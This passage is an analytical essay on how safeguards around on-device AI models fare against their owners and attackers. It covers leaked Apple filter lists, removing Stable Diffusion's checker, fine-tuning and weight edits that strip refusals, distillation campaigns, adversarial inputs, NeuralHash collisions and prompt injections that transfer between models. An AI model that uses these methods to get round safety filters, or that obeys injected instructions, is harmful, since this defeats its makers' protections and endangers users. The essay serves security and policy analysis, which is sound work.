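Apple did encrypt another part of its filters. In 2025 a developer called BlueFalconHD got the key from a running system process on a Mac and published the decrypted rules. According to SourcePulse's *apple_generative_model_safety_decrypted*, the files list phrases that make the system reject a text, phrases that it deletes, and patterns that catch variations in wording, sorted by region and language. In the thread *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters* on the forum Tildes, readers found many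 slurs and insults in the files, apparently there to keep the image generator from illustrating them. The American rules for suggested email replies also block "white people" and "illegal immigrant". The Danish rules block Danish translations of the same phrases, which led one reader to conclude that Apple was mainly worried about the American press.

The rules look crude partly because they are stopgaps. Apple (2025) says that when it discovers a new risk, it works on a fix for later versions of the model and may meanwhile add terms to an "overrides list". A slur on the list might trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the phone from making a custom emoji. Apple's broader protection comes from the main model's safety training and from guardrail models trained to intercept harmful prompts.

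Someone who reads the leaked rules can see which words Apple left out, pick a phrase that isn't on the list, or copy the list into another product. The danger is limited, because reading the rules doesn't switch them off, reveal how the guardrail models classify a sentence with no forbidden words, or make the main model more willing to help.

Apple gives developers an official way to turn off some of the filtering. While testing the 2025 software, developers complained in the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* that the guardrails blocked ordinary news stories and questions about purifying water on a camping trip. In one test version, the guardrails blocked a question about the capital of France, though the same developer got answers about the fictional places Gondor and Westeros. An Apple employee recommended a setting that turns the guardrails off for jobs such as summarizing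 an article, but warned that the model "may refuse to answer anyway". A developer notes in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* that the setting does not apply when an app asks the model for structured data.

Anyone with a suitable Mac can write an app that uses this setting. For the jobs it covers, the owner can remove the filter without an attack, leaving only the model's own refusals.

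### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

In August 2022, Stability AI and its academic partners published everything needed to run the image generator Stable Diffusion on a home computer with a good graphics card. It came with a safety checker, a separate component that compared each finished picture with a fixed set of forbidden concepts and blanked out the picture if it came too close. Users could remove the checker with a trivial change to the program because it ran on their own machines. Some popular free interfaces left it out or turned it off by default.

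The makers had also tried to keep the concepts secret by publishing them only as lists of numbers. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out what the numbers stood for within months. All the concepts concerned sexual content, so the checker let violence and gore through.

For version 2.0, in November 2022, Stability AI moved the safeguard into the training data by filtering out sexual images before training. Users complained about the results, partly because the filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people. The company relaxed the filter in version 2.1 a few weeks later.

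Makers of image generators now have other options. Apple runs its current one on servers, where users can't remove the filter. But a filter on a machine that someone else controls still has the same basic weakness, because the owner doesn't have to fool the filter if they can run the model without it.

### How little it takes to remove refusals

A refusal is harder to delete than a filter because it isn't a separate program. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much an attacker gains from having the weights. The paper tests Meta's Llama models, which Meta trains to refuse harmful requests, with one attack that requires only control over the text the model receives and another that requires its weights. Neither attack retrains the model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded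 on one benchmark.

| Size of the Llama model | No attack | Control of the text | Altered weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 15% | 30% | 68% | 80% |
| 3 billion | 16% | 37% | 59% | 89% |
| 8 billion | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |

Controlling the text roughly doubles the attacker's success on the two smaller models, one of which is about the size of Apple's standard on-device model. Access to the weights helps much more, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. Kuo and colleagues tried only one fixed version of the text attack, and think a more elaborate one could do better. With altered weights, they counted a request as successful if any of several dozen variants worked.

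Retraining is more reliable still. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights in nine ways. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth, because a model that answers anything is little help to an attacker if it is no longer capable enough to be useful. Every model could be pushed above 0.74, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

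Larger models were no harder to change. In a preliminary test with just 64 training examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 0.93. Their 8-billion-weight versions had scored 0.81 and 0.83 under the same type of attack. These results give no reason to expect that a 20-billion-weight model on a phone would keep its refusals any better than a small one.

Developers can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that retraining on harmless data still made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, trace the damage to changes in the parts of a model's internal calculations involved in refusing. Their retraining method leaves those parts unchanged, and they report that it keeps refusals about as strong as in the original model. This helps developers who want to adapt a model without weakening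 its refusals, but a device owner can choose not to use it.

### Weights designed to resist

The maker cannot control how a model is used or changed after releasing its weights, so any lasting defense has to be in the weights themselves. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model so that later retraining fails or backfires.

Most of these defenses failed in *TamperBench*. The best-known, TAR, trains the model to resist simulated attacks. It reduced the worst-case score of an 8-billion-weight Llama by 0.12, but the model's score on the general test fell from 45 percent to about 18 percent. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues themselves applied seven defenses to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

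Some defenses work against a weak attacker. When retraining was limited to 64 steps on data that was 2 percent harmful, a carefully tuned defense called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR brought any model's score below 0.82. A host that lets customers retrain its model can inspect their data and limit the training, so it may only have to face weak attacks. A device owner who has the weights is not subject to these controls and can use the strong attack.

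Kuo and colleagues found a different gap in TAR and another defense, SEAM, which both assume that an attacker will retrain the model. SEAM is designed to make harmful retraining ruin the model's other abilities, but attacks without retraining avoid this damage. On the benchmark in the table above, altering the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama without retraining raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 2 to 73 percent with SEAM and from 5 to 26 percent with TAR.

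Their explanation is that attackers seldom need to teach a model anything harmful, because it has already learned a great deal in its original training. These defenses make refusals harder to remove but don't erase the knowledge the refusals hide. Kuo and colleagues propose a further layer of training that lowers the success of their attacks by 10 to 20 percent but also leaves that knowledge in place.

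### Knowledge the model never had

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests filtering a model's training data. The researchers removed text about biology topics that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They measured related "proxy" knowledge to avoid testing dangerous knowledge directly. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required completing a statement, and their general knowledge was intact.

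The filtered models also resisted retraining far better than models with safeguards added afterward. They showed substantial resistance to up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of other defenses often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, but that outside testers put the best of them at several hundred. *Deep Ignorance* is also a report by the defense's developers, so its 10,000-step result deserves some of the same caution. Still, filtering should be harder to undo, because retraining can quickly bring back a suppressed answer but has to teach missing knowledge from the beginning, and the attacker needs the material to teach it with.

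On multiple-choice questions, a method applied after training suppressed the biology knowledge better than filtering did. The more serious limit is that filtered models can still use dangerous information if it appears in the prompt, for example because a search tool found it. An owner who can't retrain the model can therefore give it documents and ask for help with them, so the protection from filtering depends on how hard those documents are to find.

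Filtering training data also works much better against some dangers than others. A maker can identify and remove papers on dangerous viruses without hurting a model that summarizes email. But writing a convincing phishing message takes little more than the ability to write a convincing message, which a maker can't filter out of an email assistant. Apple removes profanity and "unsafe material" from its training data, a vaguer category than research on dangerous viruses. A maker also has to filter the data before training, so filtering can't fix a model that has already shipped.

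Premise 3 is therefore close to true for filters and refusals, and an owner may not need a copy of the weights to get past filters. A model's lack of knowledge is the only safeguard that remains largely effective once someone has the weights, at least for specialized subjects.

### Apple's adapters

For about a year, Apple offered developers a standalone kit for training adapters, which change the behavior of its on-device model. The kit was for the 2025 versions of Apple's operating systems, all numbered 26. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* recommends adapters for teaching the model a specialized subject, a style or a policy. It suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter takes up about 160 megabytes.

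Apple's adapter training kit did contain the base weights. Training an adapter means running examples through the whole model, and Apple tells developers to check their setup by running the "system base model assets" in the kit's folder. The kit works on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory or a Linux computer with a graphics card, so it can't have relied on a model locked inside an iPhone. The programmer scouzi1966, in *AFM7 MLX Toolkit*, identifies the file as base-model.pt and provides a program that converts it to run outside Apple's software. The converted model takes up 11.6 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, or 2.9 billion weights. That matches Apple's figure of about 3 billion for the complete model, although scouzi1966 gives about 6 billion.

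Apple had thus given the weights, ready for retraining, to any member of its developer program who accepted the terms. These developers could reach the highest degree on the earlier scale of possession without extracting anything. Apple required a separate permission to distribute an adapter in an app, but not to train one or test it locally, so it had little control over what developers did privately. Apple's guardrails are part of the software framework that normally runs the model, so a copy running outside that framework doesn't have them.

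The project by scouzi1966 uses this freedom harmlessly, to let the model handle more text at a time. Apple's framework limits the model to 4,096 tokens, while the converted copy can handle about 32,000. The project warns users not to pass on the weights, which remain Apple's property under the kit's terms. It doesn't change the model's refusals, but removing them probably wouldn't have been difficult. Hossain and colleagues used 64 examples on much larger models, which is fewer than Apple suggests for teaching its model a basic task.

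Apple ended the program with version 27 of its operating systems. When a developer asked in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* whether Apple would update the kit, Apple replied that it no longer supported adapters. In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple engineer called the kit deprecated and recommended Core AI, Apple's framework for running developers' own models on its devices.

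Neither reply gave a reason. Convenience alone may explain the decision, since each adapter worked with only one version of the system model and developers had to train a new one whenever Apple changed the model. Security may also have been a motive, but there is no direct evidence for it. Apple no longer has to give developers the base weights of its newest models to adapt, though developers who downloaded the last kit still have the 2025 model.

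### Whether small models are worth protecting

A skeptic could accept all of this and still think it unimportant. The models on phones are small, and anyone who wants one without safeguards can legally download a similar model and retrain it instead of extracting Apple's.

The skeptic is right about misuse of Apple's 2025 model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.9 percent before it was compressed for the phone and 64.4 percent after. In Apple's comparison, Alibaba's free Qwen-2.5-3B scored 66.4 percent, and the slightly larger Qwen-3-4B, also free, scored 75.1 percent. A person who wanted help with something harmful would do better to start with Qwen-3-4B, and *TamperBench* suggests that its refusals would not stop them.

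However, this objection doesn't address the maker's commercial loss if a competitor gets a model that was expensive to train. It also doesn't apply to an intruder like the one Fleshman and Lucas simulated, who uses the model already on the victim's computer because bringing another would mean downloading gigabytes and risking detection. Finally, the objection depends on the phone's model being no better than the free ones, and that might change as phones run larger models.

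Apple's 20-billion-weight model is a good test of that assumption. Its size alone doesn't prove the skeptic wrong. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8 on a laptop. Apple's model also uses only a fraction of its weights at a time, so it may be less capable than its full size suggests.

The results Apple published when it announced the model concern speech, so it is hard to tell from them how good the model is at text tasks. Listeners gave its synthetic voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for Apple's previous system, and people preferred its dictation to the old system's by 44.7 to 17.6 percent. It achieved both with only 1 billion weights active. Because these results compare the model only with Apple's own products, they don't show whether it is ahead of free alternatives. If it has an advantage worth stealing, it may well be in speech.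 A lifelike voice could be useful to a telephone scammer, though free speech models exist too.

The skeptic's case is therefore weaker for the large model than for the small one, mainly for lack of evidence. It would fail if a maker shipped a dangerous ability that no freely available model had. Such a lead seems unlikely to last long, because Hossain and colleagues put the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, and a model that fits on a phone is already well behind those. For misuse in general, then, keeping a phone model's weights secret probably matters for a few months at most, if at all. A maker's commercial interest in the weights can last longer, but it also fades. About a year after the 2025 model came out, Apple's graders preferred its same-size successor on 45.6 percent of prompts and the older model on 23.3 percent.

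## Query limits, accounts and logs

Premise 3 of the equivalence argument also covers query limits and logs, which a maker can lose even if the weights stay hidden. Someone can query a model on their own laptop all day without the maker finding out.

Every request to a hosted service must reach the provider's servers through an account, so the provider can set a rate limit, a cap on how many requests an account may send in a given time. It can also compare accounts with one another, which no single customer or app developer can do.

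A single request rarely reveals the sender's purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the company's model, Claude, to act as an expert data analyst and base its findings on real data. A consultant might send that prompt for ordinary work. But if tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, somebody is probably collecting answers to train another model.

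Anthropic says it found three such campaigns, which it attributes to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the campaign to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as a single operation.

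A provider that notices such a pattern can slow the accounts down, ask their owners for proof of identity, or close them. It can also warn other providers, as Anthropic says it does. All of these measures depend on requests passing through the provider's servers, but a local model processes them on the user's device.

### What one laptop can ask in a day

Fleshman and Lucas timed Gemini Nano in Chrome on a laptop with an ordinary graphics card. It took about 1.4 seconds per prompt. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the laptop can get through

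86,400 / 1.4 ≈ 61,700 prompts a day.

Without the graphics card, at about 3.7 seconds per prompt, it could still process more than 23,000 prompts a day. The owner needs no account and pays only for electricity. These rates are for the researchers' own prompts, and a model that writes long answers would process fewer.

At 61,700 prompts a day, one laptop would take about two and a half days to match the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Matching all 16 million would take one laptop 260 days, or ten laptops less than a month. This compares only volume, since an answer from Claude is far more useful to a competitor than one from Gemini Nano.

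Hiding the weights in an enclave changes none of these figures. A maker could program the enclave to count its answers and stop after, say, a thousand a day. That would slow down one device, but a person with five phones would get five allowances. To add up the counts, the maker would need the phones to report them, and the model would no longer work fully offline.

Unlimited use matters most for misuse that takes many requests, such as writing a different scam message for each of 50,000 people or trying thousands of wordings until one gets past a filter. A person who wants a single dangerous answer needs only a few requests, so a rate limit on a hosted service would not stop them.

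### An intruder with no account to close

An on-device model requires no account, which benefits intruders as well as the device's owner. In Fleshman and Lucas's simulated theft, an intruder already on the computer used Chrome's model to look for credentials. The model had to read a password from a photograph of a note on a desk, use it to open an encrypted archive, and pick out the one file of five that held a private key. When given a written plan, it succeeded in 41 of 50 trials. In two of the failures, it found the key but set aside the wrong file. In the other seven, it misread the password at first and ran out of steps.

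Because Chrome's model needs no account and sends no traffic to a provider, a defender could look for suspicious behavior only on the computer itself. Windows Defender, Microsoft's security software, flagged one version of the researchers' program because it behaved like a known attack kit, but missed a simpler one.

Google declined to treat the researchers' finding as a flaw, in line with its rule that code already running as the user "can do anything you can do". There is a good case for this rule, since the intruder could already read the victim's files and send them elsewhere, and could bring another model if Chrome's were locked. A lock would also have to stop an intruder with the same permissions as the legitimate user.

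Fleshman and Lucas reply that the rule leaves the problem to employers, who have few good tools for dealing with it. Two of Chrome's settings for companies fully disable the model, but neither is on by default, and both remove features that employees may want. Fleshman and Lucas propose improvements that would leave Google's rule as it is. For instance, Chrome could report use of the model to the employer's security team and show the user when the model is running, as browsers do for the camera.

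Google is right that the intruder gained no new permissions, but a hosted provider can close a thief's account without first finding a flaw in its software. Google has no equivalent measure for a model on the victim's own computer.

The danger is still modest, because an ordinary search program could have found the private key once the archive was open, and the model plans poorly on its own. When Fleshman and Lucas tested whether the model could choose and use software tools, it invented a use for an irrelevant tool a quarter of the time. They expect later versions to make fewer mistakes, because Google has good reason to improve the skills an intruder would use, such as reading documents and acting on them.

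### Counting requests without reading them

Ordinary hosting lets a provider both withhold a model's weights and monitor its use. Apple's Private Cloud Compute keeps only the first of these protections. Its models run on servers, so users never get the weights, but Apple has promised not to look at what users send.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a server uses a request only to answer it, then deletes it. The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote access that would let staff watch requests. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address. Apple therefore can't search past requests for the kind of pattern that Anthropic found.

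Apple still has to stop people from overusing expensive computers, and it does this with two kinds of token:

1. The device identifies itself to Apple, which gives it a long-lived token if the user is entitled to the service.
2. The device presents that token through the relay and receives a batch of one-time tokens. At this step Apple can limit how many it hands out, or block the long-lived token altogether.
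3. The device attaches a one-time token to each request, and Apple's gateway checks it.

Neither kind of token reveals the user's identity, because Apple issues both with blind signatures, which let a server sign a number it can't see. In the simplest version, the server publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by *N*. The signature on a token *m* is *m*ᵈ, and anyone can check it by raising it to the power *e*, which gives back *m*. To hide *m*, the device chooses a random number *r* and sends the server *m* · *r*ᵉ. The server returns

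(*m* · *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ · *r*,

and the device divides by *r* to get the signature.

Suppose *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and the device picks *m* = 5 and *r* = 2. The device calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The server raises 7 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28. The device divides 28 by 2 to get 14, a valid signature on 5. When the server later receives 5 and 14, it can't connect them with 7 and 28, because any other valid token could also have produced 7 with a different *r*. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out *d*.

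*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the limits work in practice. The researchers turned off security features on their own Macs so that they could send Apple's server model any question, which Apple offered no public way to do. The number of answers they could get was still limited. One long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, which the laptop running Gemini Nano could complete in 23 minutes. Another check disabled tokens for one to two months, and the researchers once triggered it with only 400 consecutive requests a day. They found no way around these limits by changing the software on the device, and had to collect tokens from many devices in their laboratory to finish their tests.

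Researchers also found gaps in Apple's token system. One device could obtain six long-lived tokens in a row, enough for about 6,000 requests a day if the slower check didn't disable them first. Some one-time tokens worked up to five times. Apple's servers also accepted one-time tokens with another device's long-lived token, although Apple's documentation says the servers check that the two belong together.

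Each request also carries the long-lived token in encrypted form so that Apple can one day use it to act against abuse. The server doesn't check the signature on that token, and the researchers could overwrite parts of it without losing access. For now, an attacker still needs a valid one-time token. If Apple later relies on the long-lived token to identify abusers, they could alter it to avoid being identified. Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation, but did not change the checks.

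The limits therefore offer some protection, though imperfect, and they don't require a record of what anyone asked. The table compares Private Cloud Compute, as Apple designed it, with an ordinary hosted service and with a local model whose weights are perfectly hidden.

| | Ordinary hosted service | Private Cloud Compute | Local model in a perfect enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can't read the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
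| The provider can count requests | Yes | Yes, for each token | No |
| The provider can cut off a heavy user | Yes | Yes, by blocking the token | No |
| The provider can search past requests for patterns | Yes | No | No |

Apple's servers can still filter a request, because they have to read it to answer it. But they keep nothing from one request to the next, so if a person rewords a refused request forty times, Apple has no record that would distinguish that person from forty people who each asked once.

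Apple has since extended the system. Developers of apps with fewer than 2 million downloads can now use the server model for free, with a daily limit for each user that is higher for iCloud+ subscribers. In 2026 Apple also arranged to run its most capable model on Google's servers. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises the same rules there, including no stored requests and no special access for staff, though it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

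A developer that promises never to keep its users' text gives up content logs whether the model runs on a server or on the user's device, so it is unfair to blame the loss of those logs on local models alone. But promising privacy does not require giving up request counts or the ability to suspend users, since Apple kept both while promising privacy.

### Training on a hosted model's answers

Hosting doesn't fully protect a model, because anyone who can query it can use its answers to train another model. This practice is called distillation. The original model is called the teacher, and the one trained on its answers is called the student. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, and academic researchers distill companies' models.

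Training a model on a hosted model's answers can take surprisingly few requests. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion weights. A rate limit low enough to prevent 5,000 requests would also hinder many paying customers.

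Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't steal a whole model. A company that distills Claude still needs its own model to train and the computers to train it, whereas someone who copies a weight file gets everything the model can do without any training.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the agencies called the practice "the core, not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development. According to The Next Web, the agencies described false accounts, resellers that strip out identifying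 details, and systems that automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

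People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering. Toner thought it probably wasn't the main factor. The figures for the largest campaigns come from the companies and governments making the accusations. The Chinese papers in the Reuters review support the claim that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, but they don't establish fraud on the scale Anthropic alleges.

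If Anthropic's figures are right, rate limits alone did little to stop the campaigns. Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. The operators could open more accounts instead of exceeding the limit on any one. Anthropic says that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaigns' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

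Accounts helped Anthropic more by letting it connect the requests. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could see what the company was trying to copy. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Detection evidently came too late to prevent most of the copying, since this campaign alone involved more than 13 million exchanges. But it gave Anthropic evidence to publish and details to share with other companies.

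Sharing such details matters because each provider sees only part of the traffic when a campaign is spread over several providers. Toner told the senators that American AI companies already share some information about these attacks, but that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing because it might break antitrust law. She asked the Justice Department to clarify what the law allows.

Stricter controls also affect honest customers. Toner said providers' efforts to detect misuse had had "mixed success", and warned that many ways of tightening them would also flag legitimate use. The American agencies suggested that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

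Even imperfect controls make distillation more expensive, because operators have to keep finding new accounts and routes. The controls may also make distillation a less dependable way to build models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as providers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

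Someone who distills a local model faces none of these obstacles. The teacher runs on their own computer, so no provider can cut off its answers or secretly make them worse. This probably does makers little harm for now, because distillers already manage to reach hosted models, which are better teachers than a phone-sized model. The harm would be greater if a maker gave a local model an ability that competitors couldn't find elsewhere, such as Apple's new synthetic voice. An enclave could hide the weights that produce the voice, but the device's owner could still record as much speech as they liked and train another model on it.

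## Attacks prepared on one copy, and the reach of updates

Hosted and on-device models can both misread a carefully altered picture or follow an instruction hidden in an email. With an on-device model, an attacker can search for such an input in private on a single phone. Every phone with the same version of the model holds the same weights, so an input that fools one copy should fool the others, and the attacker can then send it to strangers.

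### Finding an input that fools the model

A simple detector might take three measurements of a picture, multiply them by the weights 2, −3 and 1, add the results, and flag the picture if the total is above zero. A picture with the measurements 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the detector flags it. Someone who knows the weights can see which way to change each measurement to lower the score. Lowering the first and third by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 gives 0.68 − 0.78 + 0.04 = −0.06, so the detector no longer flags the picture.

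A real network is more complicated, but for very small changes it behaves much like such a sum. The gradient takes the place of the three weights. It measures how much the score *s* rises when each pixel gets slightly brighter, and backpropagation computes it for all the pixels at once. The simplest attack changes a picture *x* to

*x*′ = *x* − *ε* · sign(∇*s*(*x*)),

where "sign" keeps only the direction of each change and *ε* sets its size. No pixel changes by more than *ε*, but a picture has many thousands of pixels, and their effects add up.

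An attacker who can't read the weights can use trial and error, changing a few pixels at a time and keeping the changes that lower the score. This may take thousands of attempts, but the attacker can run a local model as many times as they like. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) makes this point about any detector that shows its results on the device. The paper is about plans to scan people's devices for illegal material, such as the one Apple had announced that summer.

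### NeuralHash

In early August 2021, Apple said it would look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud. A neural network on the user's device, called NeuralHash, would turn each photo into a 96-bit perceptual hash, a code that should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. If enough of an account's hashes matched those of known images, Apple could decrypt and review the matching photos.

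Apple's NeuralHash network was already on people's phones. On August 18, a GitHub user called AsuharietYgvar published details of it, and within hours someone else claimed to have made two different images with the same hash, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a collection of the day's reports. Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) noted that the software came from iOS 14.3, which predated Apple's announcement of the system. The post also criticized Apple for considering the cryptography but not how people would attack the system as a whole.

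Two different images with the same code are called a collision. An attacker could use collisions to get someone into trouble by sending them harmless pictures that the system mistakes for illegal ones. Someone who has illegal pictures could alter them slightly so that their codes no longer match.

Apple replied that the published version was not the final one and told reporters that it had expected collisions. Its servers would check every match with a second, secret hash function and discard false matches before any employee saw them. To trigger an alert, an attacker would also have needed the codes of real illegal images and about 30 collisions.

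Apple's secret server check was a good answer to the danger of false accusations, because attackers would have no copy of it on which to test their images. Roboflow, a company that makes image-recognition tools, ran the two colliding images through a different model, CLIP, which distinguished them. The images had not been designed to fool CLIP, but Roboflow argued that fooling both models at once would be much harder. The server check did less to prevent evasion, because it would examine only pictures that had already matched, and an illegal picture with an altered code would never reach it.

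Apple later withdrew the plan but left NeuralHash in its operating systems. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that it is still on all Apple devices and that Apple has not disclosed what NeuralHash now does. They took their copy from an iPhone running iOS 16.2 and converted it to run on other machines.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash gives the same 96-bit code to some different photos that nobody has altered. If the codes were spread evenly, a collection of *n* pictures would contain about *n*²/2 pairs, each with a 1 in 2⁹⁶ chance of colliding, so a collision would be expected only after roughly 2⁴⁸ pictures, or 280 trillion. With photos of faces, they found several collisions between visibly different pictures after only 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. Apple told them it had reproduced all their results and was looking for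 solutions.

Their search used only the codes that NeuralHash produced, so hiding the weights in an enclave would not have prevented it. The search also didn't let them choose which pictures collided. To make an innocent picture match a particular illegal one, an attacker has to alter the innocent picture, and other researchers have done that with changes too small to see.

### Models from Android apps

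*Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of such attacks on shipped models. The team collected 62,583 apps and found 960 models in 568 of them. Only 245 of the models were distinct, because many apps contained the same file. An input that fools a shared model may therefore work in every app that uses that model.

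Deng and colleagues assumed an attacker who can take apart apps on their own phone but can only send inputs to a victim. They built a tool that extracts a model, uses the app's code to work out what input the model takes and what its outputs mean, and gathers suitable test pictures. The tool then tries nine attacks, six of which use gradients, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. They counted a model as defeated if one of the attacks produced a wrong answer for at least 80 percent of the pictures.

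The attacks defeated 116 of the 245 models (47 percent) with the preparatory work, but only 16 without it. Much of the difficulty was in working out how to supply inputs to the models, which an attacker needs to do only once per model.

Hiding the weights seems to have helped somewhat. The attacks defeated 103 of the 204 models that the researchers could run outside their apps, compared with 13 of the 41 that they could only query through an app. The two groups contain different models, so encryption may not explain the whole difference. In a separate test, rounding the weights lowered the attacks' success by 5 to 10 percent.

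One of the extracted models detects sexual images and appears in 19 social and video apps, including one with more than 10 million installations. Deng and colleagues altered a photo of a dog so that the model classified it as sexual. They allowed each pixel to change by up to about 36 brightness levels, more than in the main test.

Deng and colleagues could only query the model in Nexar, a dashboard-camera app that recognizes traffic lights. They sent it 50,000 pictures, trained a surrogate model on its answers and used the surrogate's gradients to prepare ten altered pictures. Eight of the ten also fooled Nexar's model. They suggest that someone could put such a picture on the back of a car to mislead the driver behind, but they tested only image files, not signs on a road.

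Developers can make models harder to fool by adding altered pictures to the training data. On 20 of the models, this stopped an average of 37.5 percent of the attacks, but the researchers found no evidence that any app in their collection used such a defense. The models averaged only about 4 megabytes, and the attacks were on image recognition, whereas language models accept a far wider range of inputs.

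### From a phone's model to its hosted relatives

A company that ships a small model often hosts a larger one from the same family. If attacks on the small model also work on the larger one, attackers can develop them on any phone that has the small model, without being subject to the hosted service's limits or logging.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested this in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* using prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI assistant will read. An attack succeeded if the assistant carried out the hidden instruction, for example by emailing a stranger. The researchers used gradients to choose odd-looking tokens to place around the instruction, which made Qwen3-4B, a small open model, more likely to obey it. They then tried the successful attacks, unchanged, on other models.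 The table distinguishes attacks tailored to one task from general ones meant for many tasks.

| Model tested | Tailored attacks | General attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where they were prepared) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

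The attacks kept much of their effectiveness on other Qwen models, even one almost 60 times as large, but mostly failed against other companies' hosted models. Even attacks prepared against GPT-5 itself worked less than 5 percent of the time.

Hofer and colleagues also had another language model write and revise ordinary-looking instructions, using only the target's responses. On Qwen3-4B this succeeded about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent for the gradient method, which requires the model's weights. That method worked about as well when random guesses replaced the gradient. An attacker who can only question a phone's language model may therefore be at little disadvantage without its weights.

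Other kinds of attack carry over between unrelated models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested web pages designed to hijack an assistant that browses the web. The researchers prepared the pages against an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and kept those that worked in at least two of three runs. The same pages then hijacked assistants based on a 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 and the 30-billion-weight Muse-Glimmer more than 80 percent of the time, whatever defense the assistants used. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hofer and colleagues' result, because the strings of odd tokens in their test probably depended more on the details of one model, and the hosted models they tested were stronger targets.

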